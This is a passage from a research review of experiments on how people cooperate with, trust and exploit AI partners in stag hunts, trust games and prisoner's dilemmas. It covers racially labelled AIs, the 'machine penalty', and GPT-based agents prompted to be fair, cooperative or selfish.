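Cave and Dihal's argument is about culture and rests on interpretation, but some of the experiments they review support applying it to individual behaviour. In one, people played a video game in which they had to shoot armed targets and spare unarmed ones. Whatever their own race, players showed the same bias against robots coloured to look Black as people show against Black humans. In-group favouritism can't explain why Black players shared this bias. But Cave and Dihal also cite an experiment in which people felt closer to a virtual agent of their own race, which fits in-group favouritism better.

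Racial hierarchy explains the "Non-White" participants' preferences well, and also why many White participants in the first study doubted the intelligence of the Black-labelled AI. It explains Black participants' responses less well. In the first study, they scored higher with the Black-labelled AI and more often saw it as cooperating, and in the second, they thought well of the AI under either label.

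The results for the unlabelled AI are a bigger problem. If people assume that an AI is White by default, they should treat an unlabelled AI much like a White-labelled one. The two studies depart from this prediction in opposite directions. In the first, White participants scored far higher with the unlabelled AI than with the White-labelled one. In the second, both Black and White participants viewed the unlabelled AI negatively, although Dulam and Dancy report that they viewed the White-labelled AI favourably.

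Dulam and Dancy suggest that some participants may have avoided criticising an AI with a racial label because they feared seeming prejudiced. This would explain why negative opinions appeared mostly where nobody had mentioned race. It would also make the survey a poor measure of what people thought of the labelled AIs, including whether they really preferred the White-labelled one.

A shared race may also matter more to some people than to others. Cheung, Quimpo and Smoley (2024), in *Implicit bias and experience influence overall but not relative trustworthiness judgment*, note earlier findings that people tend to trust other-race faces less if they have a stronger implicit bias against that race or less contact with it. Neither Pig Chase study reports measuring racial attitudes or asking whether participants saw the AI as part of their group. Without an answer to that question, it is unclear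 whether a matching label failed because people don't favour in-group AIs or because the description didn't make the AI seem in-group.

### What the scores measure

Atkins and colleagues interpreted higher scores as greater willingness to cooperate, because catching the pig earns more points than leaving. But two equally willing people can get very different scores. Catching the pig in 8 actions earns 17 points, while catching it in 16 earns 9. Over 12 trials, that difference adds up to 96 points, more than the gap between any two cells in the first study.

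Failing to catch the pig lowers the score even more. A participant who catches it in 10 actions earns 15 points, while one who chases it for all 25 actions without success loses 25, a difference of 40 points. The first study's 13-point advantage for a matching label is therefore equivalent to catching about a third of one extra pig over the whole session.

Skill matters in this game. When Xiong and colleagues invited ten doctoral students to play the contest version, their trained program scored 28% higher than the students. Dulam and Dancy note that many of their participants may not have realised that the AI moved only when they did. If a participant stood still and waited for the AI to close in, it would never approach, even if the participant wanted to cooperate.

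Random assignment should spread skilled players evenly across the labels, so differences in skill shouldn't bias the comparison between labels, though they add a lot of noise. Differences in skill could also explain why White participants scored higher than Black participants overall, for example if the groups differed in video game experience, which neither paper reports measuring.

Even if the label did affect scores, it may not have affected people's willingness to cooperate. In the second study, participants caught the pig between 60% and 70% of the time in every condition, and Dulam and Dancy attribute the differences in scores to the number of actions participants used. A label might have made people more attentive or more hesitant without changing their decision to go after the pig.

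The share of trials in which participants left is a more direct measure of that decision. In the second study, participants caught the pig in 67% of trials, ran out of actions in 21%, left in 12% and ran out of time in 1%. But the instructions in both studies told everyone to leave through the right-hand exit on trial 8 as an attention check. Dulam and Dancy report excluding the three practice trials from their analysis but do not mention excluding trial 8.

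If the trial in which participants were instructed to leave was kept, it was one of 12 scored trials, or 8.3%. If every participant obeyed, that trial would account for more than two thirds of all exits, and participants would have chosen to leave in only about 4% of the other 11 trials.

The comparison between labels would become even less informative. Exit rates ranged from 9% to 12% across conditions, which would leave about 1% to 4% for voluntary exits. Dulam and Dancy report that "Non-White" participants, and to a lesser extent Black participants, exited slightly more often with a Black-labelled AI. Differences this small could arise because more people remembered the instruction for trial 8 in some conditions than in others.

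### A simulated player

Dulam and Dancy also built a computer model of a participant to find out what strategies people were using. They used ACT-R, a framework for simulating how people perceive, remember and choose actions. The model contains rules such as "move towards the pig", and each rule has a utility that changes with experience:

new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility)

The default value of α is 0.2. If a rule has a utility of 10 and leads to a reward of 25, its utility rises by a fifth of the difference, to 13. When several rules apply, the model favours those with higher utility. It decides whether to leave based on the AI's distance from the pig. If the model reaches the pig first, it can turn on the spot until the AI arrives.

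After more than 150 runs, Dulam and Dancy compared the model's average running total with each group's. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the model accounts for all the variation in the data.

| Participants | Black-labelled AI | White-labelled AI | No racial label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Non-White" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Black | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

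The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because players with quite different strategies can produce similar curves. A running total climbs steadily for anyone who gains more than they lose. Only 79 of the 935 participants turned on the spot as the model does.

The model also does not include the AI's label as an input. It still fitted "Non-White" participants equally well with the Black-labelled and White-labelled AIs, although this group had the clearest preference between them. Either the preference hardly affected how they played, or running totals are too crude to reveal it. The model's failure with Black participants is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect different strategies, different skill or just flatter curves.

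In *Modeling A Human-AI Cooperation Task In ACT-R*, Dancy and Dwivedi (2023) proposed connecting ACT-R to ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to give the simulated player some historical and social knowledge about race. The 2025 model is a baseline without that knowledge, so it can't explain why a racial label would change anyone's play.

### Is leaving the risk-dominant choice?

Dulam and Dancy describe catching the pig as the payoff-dominant strategy and leaving as the risk-dominant strategy. Whether leaving is risk-dominant depends on how much a player loses when a chase fails. Neither paper gives a threshold for that loss, but we can estimate one from the rules.

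The program in these experiments always chased the pig, although participants didn't know that. So p here has to be the chance that the chase succeeds, which depends on the participant's skill and the pig's movements as well as on the partner.

If actions were free and a failed chase cost nothing, R would be 25, T and P would both be 5, and S would be 0. The threshold would be

p* = (5 − 0) / ((25 − 5) + (5 − 0)) = 5/25 = 0.2

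and catching the pig would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Leaving would be the safe choice only in the maximin sense.

Action costs change this. Suppose that a successful chase takes 10 actions and leaving at once takes 3, so that they earn 15 and 2 points. Someone who chases until the actions run out ends with −25. The threshold is then

p* = (2 + 25) / ((15 − 2) + (2 + 25)) = 27/40 = 0.675

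and leaving is risk-dominant after all. A participant who thinks the chase has an even chance of success expects to lose 5 points by chasing and to gain 2 by leaving.

Participants don't have to keep chasing until their actions run out. Xiong and colleagues point out that leaving can become the better choice during a game, especially when a player is near an exit or has few actions left. Someone who starts to chase, gives up and reaches the exit after 10 actions ends with 5 − 10 = −5 points, compared with −25 for someone who chases unsuccessfully until their actions run out. The next table shows how the threshold depends on when a participant gives up a failing chase.

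| End of a failed chase | Points from failure | Threshold p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave after 10 actions | −5 | 0.35 |
| Leave after 15 actions | −10 | 0.48 |
| Leave after 20 actions | −15 | 0.57 |
| Use all 25 actions | −25 | 0.675 |

With these payoffs, catching the pig is risk-dominant for anyone who can recognise a failing chase and reach the exit within 15 actions. This assumes that they never abandon a chase that would have succeeded, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher. Even so, leaving can be called risk-dominant only if participants are slow to give up.

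Participants in the second study who didn't leave caught the pig about 75% of the time (67 of every 89 trials). This is above every threshold in the table, so chasing the pig was usually the right choice for them. The first study's participants seem to have been less successful. Under the same assumptions, someone who left at once in every trial would have scored 24 points over 12 trials or 30 over 15. Four of the six groups averaged about 24 or less, so leaving could be sensible for a clumsy player even with a partner they trusted completely.

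Little money depended on the choice either. Atkins and colleagues told participants that performing well could raise their pay from $6.50 to $7.50 an hour and then paid everyone the higher rate. Dulam and Dancy paid $7.50 for a session of about 45 minutes and describe no bonus for points.

For most participants in the second study, then, the game resembled the low-hare game, in which even a doubtful player should choose stag. A label could have changed their expectations a lot without persuading them to leave. They left in at most 12% of trials, and perhaps by choice in only 4%, so a matching label could not have made them cooperate much more.

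## The view that people discount an AI because it is a machine

In the Pig Chase experiments, the racial label varied, but every participant knew the partner was a machine. On one view, that knowledge matters more than any group label. Its effect in stag hunts looks small, since people have chosen the stag about 6 percentage points less often with an AI than with a human. It is still unclear whether they do so because they expect less cooperation from the AI or because they care less about what happens to it.

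### Mistrust and exploitation

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the machine penalty as people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial than with a human. They review a 2019 experiment on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that separated what the partner was from what participants believed it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that their partner was a bot.

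The penalty has two explanations. The first is mistrust, where people cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to cooperate less. The second is exploitation, where people expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a human but feel free to take advantage of it. Yasseri and colleagues similarly distinguish between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to return them.

We can't tell which explanation is right from choices in a prisoner's dilemma, because both predict more defection against an AI. In a stag hunt, deserting a cooperative partner lowers a player's own payoff, so greed can't be the reason if people choose stag less often with an AI.

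Another remaining explanation, besides mistrust, is that people care less about an AI than about a human, which raises their threshold for choosing stag. In the earlier game with payoffs of 200, 100 and 0, someone who thinks either partner is 45% likely to choose stag could choose stag with a human they care about (p* = 0.40) and hare with an AI they don't care about (p* = 0.50). Distinguishing mistrust from indifference requires measuring how likely people think their partner is to cooperate.

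### The first test

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played one game once, with either an anonymous human or an AI. In the first four experiments, the instructions said that the AI was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do. The AI cooperated at the same rates as people had with each other in the same game. Participants also predicted their partner's choice, half before making their own choice and half after.

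In this version of the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 for themselves. The table also includes chicken, where each player does best by defecting if the partner cooperates, but both get nothing if they both defect.

| Situation | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
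| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The second player in the trust game provides the clearest evidence of exploitation. This player already knows that the first player has cooperated, so mistrust can't explain why people were less than half as likely to return the favour to an AI. Cooperation with the AI was also 13 points lower in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, although expectations did not differ significantly in either game.

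In the stag hunt, a player who chose stag earned 100 points if their partner also chose stag and nothing otherwise, while a player who chose hare earned 50. Stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 50% likely to choose it (p* = 0.5). Of the 105 people with a human partner, 90 (86%) chose stag, as did 80 of the 100 (80%) with an AI partner. The difference was not significant (p = 0.139, one-sided), and the share who expected their partner to choose stag was nearly the same in both groups.

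Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt to test whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who chooses hare while the partner chooses stag finishes 50 points ahead of the partner but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Of the people who expected the AI to choose stag, 9% chose hare, compared with 2% of those who expected a human to choose stag. The researchers attributed this difference to people being less confident in their predictions about the AI, not to rivalry.

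If that is correct, expectations were not quite equal. A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how sure people are, and at these payoffs a player who values money at its square root should choose stag only if they are at least 71% sure that their partner will too. Slightly lower confidence in an AI could therefore lead some cautious people to choose hare while still predicting that the AI will choose stag.

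In the last experiment, the second player could take a risk that helped the first player but could not earn the second player anything extra. The first player then decided whether to return the favor. When the second player was human, 43% did, compared with 22% when it was an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a human. In another experiment, participants were told that the AI's earnings would go to an institution it represented, but they still exploited it in the trust game. So knowing that someone benefits from an AI's earnings is probably not enough to stop people exploiting it, at least when the beneficiary is an unnamed institution.

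### Is an AI just another outsider?

Karpus and colleagues argue that people were not treating the AI as an out-group member. When people cooperate less with human out-group members, they also tend to expect less cooperation from them. If participants had seen the AI the same way, they should have expected less cooperation from it too.

This argument works only if participants saw the anonymous human partner as a member of their own group. According to bounded generalized reciprocity, people treat outsiders and strangers alike, so participants who saw the human as a stranger would expect the same of the human as of an out-group AI. Participants may have seen the human as in-group, since Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers favour each other.

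Exploitation is better evidence that people do not see an AI as an ordinary outsider, because they treated the AI worse than an anonymous human whenever they could profit from doing so.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well, and found a similar pattern. People behaved less prosocially towards artificial partners by 0.65 standard deviations, for example by sharing less in dictator games. But they were about as willing to take a risk on an artificial partner as on a human one (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations).

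Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found the reverse for groups of people, with less favouritism in situations like the dictator game (0.19) than in social dilemmas and similar games (0.42). People seem to be less generous towards machines and less trusting of human outsiders. The comparison is rough because the 0.65 figure comes from only nine studies and covers more than dictator games.

### ChatGPT as a stand-in for a person

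People may treat an AI badly because they think nobody is hurt when it loses. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, removed this reason by having ChatGPT decide for a real participant, who received whatever it earned. In their preregistered online experiment, 2,905 people played five games without feedback. In the stag hunt, both players got 8 if they both hunted stag and 4 if they both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the stag hunter got 1 and the hare hunter 5. Hunting stag therefore paid more on average if the partner's chance of hunting stag was above 0.5, the same threshold as in the earlier study.

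In four of the six treatments, participants decided once with a human partner and once with ChatGPT. They chose stag 76% of the time with the human and 70% with ChatGPT, a highly significant difference. ChatGPT always chose stag, so anyone who chose hare with it gave up 3 points.

Participants also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma (49% against 56%). Deserting a cooperative partner raises a player's payoff from 5 to 8 in that game but lowers it from 8 to 5 in the stag hunt. If people cooperated less with ChatGPT mainly out of greed, the gap should be much larger in the prisoner's dilemma. It was only about one percentage point larger than in the stag hunt, which suggests that people mainly trusted ChatGPT less or cared less about it.

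Dvorak and colleagues also tested whether people would treat ChatGPT more like a human if it took on the preferences of the person it represented. In half the treatments, participants answered seven questions such as "Fairness or Efficiency?", and the researchers told ChatGPT to act like someone who had given those answers. Personalisation did not help. An index averaging decisions from all five games was 0.66 with it and 0.65 without it, although a small change in the stag hunt alone could be missed in that average.

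This result matters for in-group AI because one way to make an AI seem in-group is to have it represent a member of the group. But the personalisation may have been too weak. Personalising the AI with seven questions raised participants' ratings of how well its decisions matched the other person's preferences from 1.54 to 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4. People still weren't convinced that the AI represented anyone.

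### Two studies, one gap

The two studies estimated almost the same penalty for the AI in the stag hunt, 5.7 points in the first and about 6 in the second, but it was highly significant in the second and not significant in the first. The first study had around 100 people in each group, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +16 points, so its data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for the AI to a large penalty. Even if the true penalty was 6 points, a study of that size had only about a 30% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test.

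The second study's interval is much narrower, at about 4 to 8 points, because this comparison included 1,936 people and each of them decided for both kinds of partner. Some people choose stag with almost anyone, and comparing each person with themselves removes this source of noise. If Dvorak and colleagues had split the same people into two separate groups, the interval would have been about twice as wide.

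However, as in the Klee and Kandinsky experiment, facing both kinds of partner may have led people to think the difference should matter. Karpus and colleagues showed each person only one kind. The later study therefore gives a more precise estimate, but it may exaggerate the penalty.

The trust game results are harder to reconcile. In the later study, people were 12 percentage points less likely to trust ChatGPT with their money than to trust a human. In the earlier study, first players trusted the AI slightly more often than the human, and the 95% interval excludes a drop of more than about 9 points. The two games had different rules and used different AIs. ChatGPT was a real product that people could already have opinions about, while the earlier AI was an unnamed program that participants knew only from its description.

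### Do people expect less of an AI?

In the earlier study, predictions were about the same for AI and human partners. In the later one, participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

Participants in the two studies answered different questions. Karpus and colleagues asked each participant what the partner would do in their game. Dvorak and colleagues used a questionnaire after all the games to ask about AI and humans in general. Someone could consider AI less trustworthy than people and still expect it to choose stag in a game where both players earn the most if they both choose stag. People who had just chosen hare with ChatGPT may also have given it a low rating to justify their choice.

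Both methods have weaknesses, and the predictions were not very precise. In the stag hunt, the 95% interval is consistent with people expecting stag from the AI anywhere from 10 percentage points less often to 12 points more often than from the human. Combining the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the first players in the trust game narrows the interval. Across these four situations, 65% of people expected cooperation from a human and 64% from an AI, but a true drop of up to 8 points is still plausible. Both studies could therefore be right if people trust AI only slightly less than humans.

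Lower trust may not fully explain why a smaller share of participants chose stag with ChatGPT. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person (2.99 against 3.26). Relative to the spread of answers, this gap was about twice the gap in trustworthiness. Some participants may have expected ChatGPT to choose stag but cared less about letting down the person it was deciding for.

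People may also expect an AI to be different without expecting it to be uncooperative. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* reprints the abstract of "Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games". Participants played a game in which each player tries to guess a fraction of the average guess, and perfectly rational players would all guess zero. They guessed lower numbers against language models than against humans, and guessed zero more often. In a stag hunt, expecting a rational partner doesn't settle what to do, because game theorists disagree about whether rational players follow payoff dominance or risk dominance.

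### How common is exploitation?

The penalty varies a lot between experiments on the one-round prisoner's dilemma. It was 13 points in the study by Karpus and colleagues and about 7 in the one with ChatGPT. In Bazazi and colleagues' experiment with gendered partners, people cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) also found no difference in one-round games. Its laboratory experiment at Jaume I University in Spain used an artificial agent that, like ChatGPT above, acted on behalf of a human. When the game lasted several rounds, people cooperated less with the agent than with other humans. They were also more likely to defect against the agent when they expected it to cooperate.

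This is direct evidence of exploitation, and it weakens the idea that people stop exploiting an AI once a real person stands to lose. It may have appeared only in repeated games because people need to see a partner cooperate before they feel safe taking advantage of it. People may also worry less about retaliation or guilt when they exploit a machine over several rounds than when they exploit a human. Neither motive would make hare more profitable in a stag hunt, so the penalty there could stay small even where exploitation is common.

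### When other people may be using AI

People may also become less willing to commit to a joint project when they know their human partners might be consulting an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this at the University of Bonn with a four-player weakest-link (minimum-effort) game. Each participant divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. The private project paid 1 coin per hour. The joint project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour contributed by the member who contributed least.

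If players could choose only 0 or 20 hours, choosing 20 would pay 32 coins if everyone did the same and nothing otherwise, while choosing 0 would always pay 20 coins. Choosing 20 hours would therefore be better only if the chance that all three others also chose it was above 20/32, or 0.625. If they decided independently, each would have to be about 86% likely to choose 20 hours.

Small doubts about each person therefore add up to a large doubt about the group. If each is 90% likely to make full effort, the chance that all three do is 73%. If each is 84% likely, that chance falls to 59%, and zero effort becomes the better choice.

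The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half knew that this rule applied to everyone in their group, while the other half learned that some members might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that the possibility of AI use would raise effort, because AI could help people see that they earn the most when everyone makes full effort.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
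| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours given to the joint project | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Hours expected from others | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Felt closeness to these members (1 to 11) | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Effort fell by about 18% instead. The difference was barely significant, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 4.4 hours. Expected effort fell by nearly as much as effort itself, which is consistent with mistrust.

Participants also stated how many hours they would give for each possible lowest contribution by the others. Their answers were almost identical in the two conditions. So people were still willing to match the others once they knew what the others would do. This is evidence against spite or rivalry, but it doesn't rule out indifference, because even a selfish player earns the most by matching the lowest contribution.

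The same participants had first played a public goods game, in which matching the others' contributions costs money. Those who tended to match others did so less closely when some group members might have been using AI. Mistrust can't explain this, because participants were responding to stated contributions. They seem to have felt less obliged to reciprocate, as people did towards the AI in the trust game. But thinking about free-riding first may also have made participants more pessimistic in the weakest-link game.

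The participants had some reason to be unsure what an AI would recommend. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the weakest-link game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full 20 hours 95 times.

The Bonn result seems to conflict with a result from the ChatGPT experiment. When Dvorak and colleagues didn't tell participants whether a human or ChatGPT would decide, people behaved much as they did with a human, even though they expected others to delegate. The results may differ partly because the stag hunt had only one partner and a threshold of 0.5. The Bonn game required confidence in three people at once, so the same doubt could have had a larger effect.

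### Letting an AI choose for you

Dvorak and colleagues let some participants hand their own decisions to ChatGPT. These participants handed over 24% of their stag hunt choices when the partner would know and 28% when the partner would not, the lowest rates for any decision in the experiment. They handed over more than half of their decisions about whether to trust a partner with money. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that most people wanted to choose stag and didn't want to risk the AI choosing something else.

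Delegating a decision to an AI agent can also change the decision. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, reported the first results of a preregistered project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants. People controlled their agents by setting rules or goals, selecting training data or writing prompts. Delegation reduced cooperation in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (also called chicken), but made people more generous in the dictator game. The report gives no effect sizes, so the drop in the stag hunt could be small.

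If the drop holds up, it would give people good reason to expect less of an AI that acts for someone else. ChatGPT always chose stag when given only the game's instructions and a sketch of a personality, but an agent that a cautious person has programmed may choose hare, so trusting it less wouldn't be prejudice against machines.

People may also discount advice from an AI. *Chatbot or Humanaut* compared human and AI advice in one-round games, and its 2024 appendix reports that players cooperated more in stag hunts after human advice than after AI advice.

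### Is the penalty larger than the effect of a group label?

In the stag hunt, the penalty for being a machine seems about as large as the effect of an in-group label. Imagawa and colleagues' participants chose stag 7 percentage points more often with an in-group human than with one whose group they didn't know. The penalty for ChatGPT was 6 points, in a game with the same threshold of 0.5. If the two effects added up, people would choose stag about as often with an in-group AI as with a human whose group they didn't know. Nobody has yet tested this with a stag hunt that varies both the partner's group and whether the partner is a machine. The label might also have less effect when the partner is a machine, as seemed to happen with shared gender in the prisoner's dilemma.

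Whether a partner is a machine can matter far more when people can profit from exploiting it. Second players in the trust game were 41 points less likely to return an AI's trust than a human's, and no group label in the experiments above had an effect that large on choices in a comparable game. But this penalty can disappear or reverse, even in such games. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), some AI agents that could talk to people overcame it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who chatted with their partner before every round cooperated about 8 points more with an AI than with a human.

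## The view that a partner's behaviour matters more than its label

Most experiments on the machine penalty gave people one choice, or several without feedback, so participants knew little about their partner except its description. Someone who works with an AI for longer can also watch what it does. Another view is that a label, whether "machine" or "one of us", affects at most the first few choices, because people soon rely on what they have seen. The experiments partly support this view. People respond strongly to what an AI does and promises, but in one long game the label "bot" still lowered cooperation after dozens of rounds.

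### How a label wears off

Suppose Ann and Bob each play a repeated stag hunt with a separate copy of the same AI, and p* is 0.5. Ann's copy has an out-group label, and she puts the chance that it will choose stag at 0.45. Bob's has an in-group label, and he puts the chance at 0.60. So in the first round, Ann chooses hare and Bob chooses stag.

How soon their choices converge depends on how firmly they hold these beliefs. Suppose each belief carries as much weight as 12 rounds of experience. Ann then starts as if she had already seen 5.4 stags in 12 rounds, and Bob as if he had seen 7.2. If the AI chooses stag in each of the next k rounds, their beliefs become

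Ann: (5.4 + k) / (12 + k)

Bob: (7.2 + k) / (12 + k)

| Stags seen so far | Ann's belief | Ann's next choice | Bob's belief | Bob's next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | Hare | 0.60 | Stag |
| 1 | 0.49 | Hare | 0.63 | Stag |
| 2 | 0.53 | Stag | 0.66 | Stag |
| 5 | 0.61 | Stag | 0.72 | Stag |
| 10 | 0.70 | Stag | 0.78 | Stag |

Both choose stag from the third round on, though their beliefs are still 0.13 apart, so the label affects their expectations long after it stops affecting their choices. If Ann's starting belief had carried as much weight as 100 rounds, she would have needed to see 11 stags instead of two before choosing stag. A mild prejudice can therefore outlast a stronger one if it is held more firmly.

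### When hare hides the evidence

Ann changed her mind because she could see the AI's choice even when she chose hare. Outside the laboratory, choosing hare often means working alone, so she would not find out what the AI would have done. If choosing hare ends the interaction, Ann leaves in the first round with her belief still at 0.45 and has no reason to choose differently next time, while Bob goes on to share the stag with an identical partner. The label then has a permanent effect, even though the AI would have chosen stag with Ann every time.

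Ann can also get stuck if the game continues. Suppose the AI plays tit-for-tat, so it starts with stag and then copies its partner's previous choice. Ann chooses hare in the first round, sees the AI choose stag, and raises her belief to 0.49. That is still too low, so she chooses hare again. This time the AI copies her first hare, and her belief falls to 0.46. From then on, both choose hare, and Ann takes this as confirmation of her doubts.

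A player who looks ahead might avoid this trap by accepting a small loss now for the chance of a long run of shared stags. In the earlier game with payoffs of 200, 100 and 0, if Ann thinks her partner has a 0.45 chance of choosing stag, trying stag once lowers her expected payoff by only 10 points.

### One AI among four players

*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether a label matters when people play together for ten rounds. Each group had three people and a bot, which the instructions described as human to 114 participants and as an AI to 122. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

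In each round, players had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and split it four ways, so players got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed, and a selfish player would contribute nothing.

Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the bot had. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and the 90% interval excludes a gap of more than about 4 tokens in either direction. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would lower contributions, so they were not looking for a null result, but they had not preregistered the equivalence test.

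According to the paper's subtitle, cooperation is driven by behaviour, not identity, but the experiment supports only part of this. Neither the bot's label nor its own behaviour made a significant difference, and contributions largely overlapped whether the bot gave everything or nothing. People did give more after the rest of the group had given more, but they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed. The experiment therefore can't show that people relied on evidence about the AI instead of its label, because they had almost no such evidence.

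Mutzner and colleagues now call their finding "bounded" normative equivalence and limit it to groups like these, where people are the majority, nobody can talk, and individual contributions stay hidden. They point to another study in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. They also warn that people might respond differently to an AI whose choices they can see. Excluding the roughly 19% of participants who doubted the description of their group did not produce a significant label effect, but it made the estimate less precise.

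The main analysis also uses the previous round to predict each contribution, so it starts with round 2 and leaves out the first choice, where a label should matter most. However, average contributions differed by only a few tokens throughout.

Participants rated the AI as trustworthy and as part of the team, but more as a tool than as a teammate. They also reported slightly less pressure to do what the group expected. People can evidently cooperate as usual in a group that includes an AI without seeing the AI as one of them.

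### Three kinds of agent with one label

Experimenters can test whether behaviour matters by keeping the label the same and changing what the AI does. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

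The partners were either other students or agents based on the language model GPT-4. Some agents were prompted to care about both players' payoffs, some only about their own, and some to value fairness while putting their own interests slightly first. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that their partners could be either.

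Among students who knew what their partners were, cooperation with the fair agents did not differ significantly from cooperation with humans. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agents than with humans, and almost one standard deviation lower with the selfish agents. All three kinds of agent had the same label, so the differences between them must come from what they wrote and did. Students who did not know what their partners were showed the same pattern.

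Students knew they would get a new partner in every round, so they had no reason to build a reputation with an agent. What they learned from one agent could affect only how they treated later ones. In effect, they were learning what "intelligent machines" were like in this experiment, which suggests that people can generalise from an AI's behaviour to others with the same label.

Agents that almost always cooperated did worse than fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises. The researchers argue that fair agents behaved more like people, who cooperate but stop when others don't. Students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and less with agents that broke none or many. But this is a correlation, and the prompts also affected what the agents wrote. Fair agents more often persuaded students to agree to cooperate than other agents did, so the broken promises may not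 explain the result.

Students' expectations offer a simpler explanation. When they guessed how often other participants had cooperated with the cooperative agents, their answers split between high and low. Some seem to have expected people to return the agents' cooperation, and others seem to have expected people to exploit it.

### Promises from GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos let people play repeatedly with the same AI. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, each game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Most participants played with the language model GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier games.

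| Partner and communication | Cooperated in first rounds | Cooperated in all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no chat | 58% | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 89% | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 83% | 76% |

Repetition makes this game a stag hunt, as in Skyrms's example of constant defectors and retaliators. Over five rounds, two retaliators earn 150 points each and two constant defectors 85. If one of each meet, the defector earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 and the retaliator 68. The threshold is

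p* = (85 − 68) / ((150 − 105) + (85 − 68)) = 17/62 = 0.27

Cooperating was therefore the best choice for anyone with even modest confidence in the AI, and the AI's behaviour justified much more confidence than that. Without chat, the AI opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games and then mostly played tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of cases. Someone who always defected could expect 105 points with such a partner, compared with 150 for always cooperating.

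Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose with experience, from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. But participants still defected in 45% of rounds in those last games, after playing with several copies of an AI that almost never defected first. If they were only updating their beliefs about the AI, they learned slowly. Anwar and Georgalos interpret the continued defection as exploitation of a cooperative AI. Some participants may also have focused on gaining 7 points now and overlooked what they would lose later. We can't tell how much the label "AI" contributed, because no participants played with a human without chat.

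A single conversation had a much larger effect than several games of good behaviour. It raised cooperation by about 34 percentage points in the first round, before participants had seen anything the AI would do in that game. Chatting again before every round added almost nothing. This fits the belief-updating account if people treat a promise as evidence. A promise also avoids the problem that choosing hare hides evidence about the partner, because it can come before anyone has to take a risk.

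The 8-point advantage of the AI over a human is less certain. It narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. People chatted with the AI at a laboratory in Lancaster, while the sessions with a human partner or no chat took place in Birmingham. This difference in location could plausibly explain a gap of 8 points but is unlikely to explain one of 35 points.

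The partner's identity may also have affected how people responded to its behaviour. When partners chatted before every round, the most common best-fitting strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI. The evidence is weak because these strategies differ only after a defection, and just 16% of rounds with the AI followed one. If the difference is real, people were more forgiving of the AI than of each other.

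### A label that lasted 50 rounds
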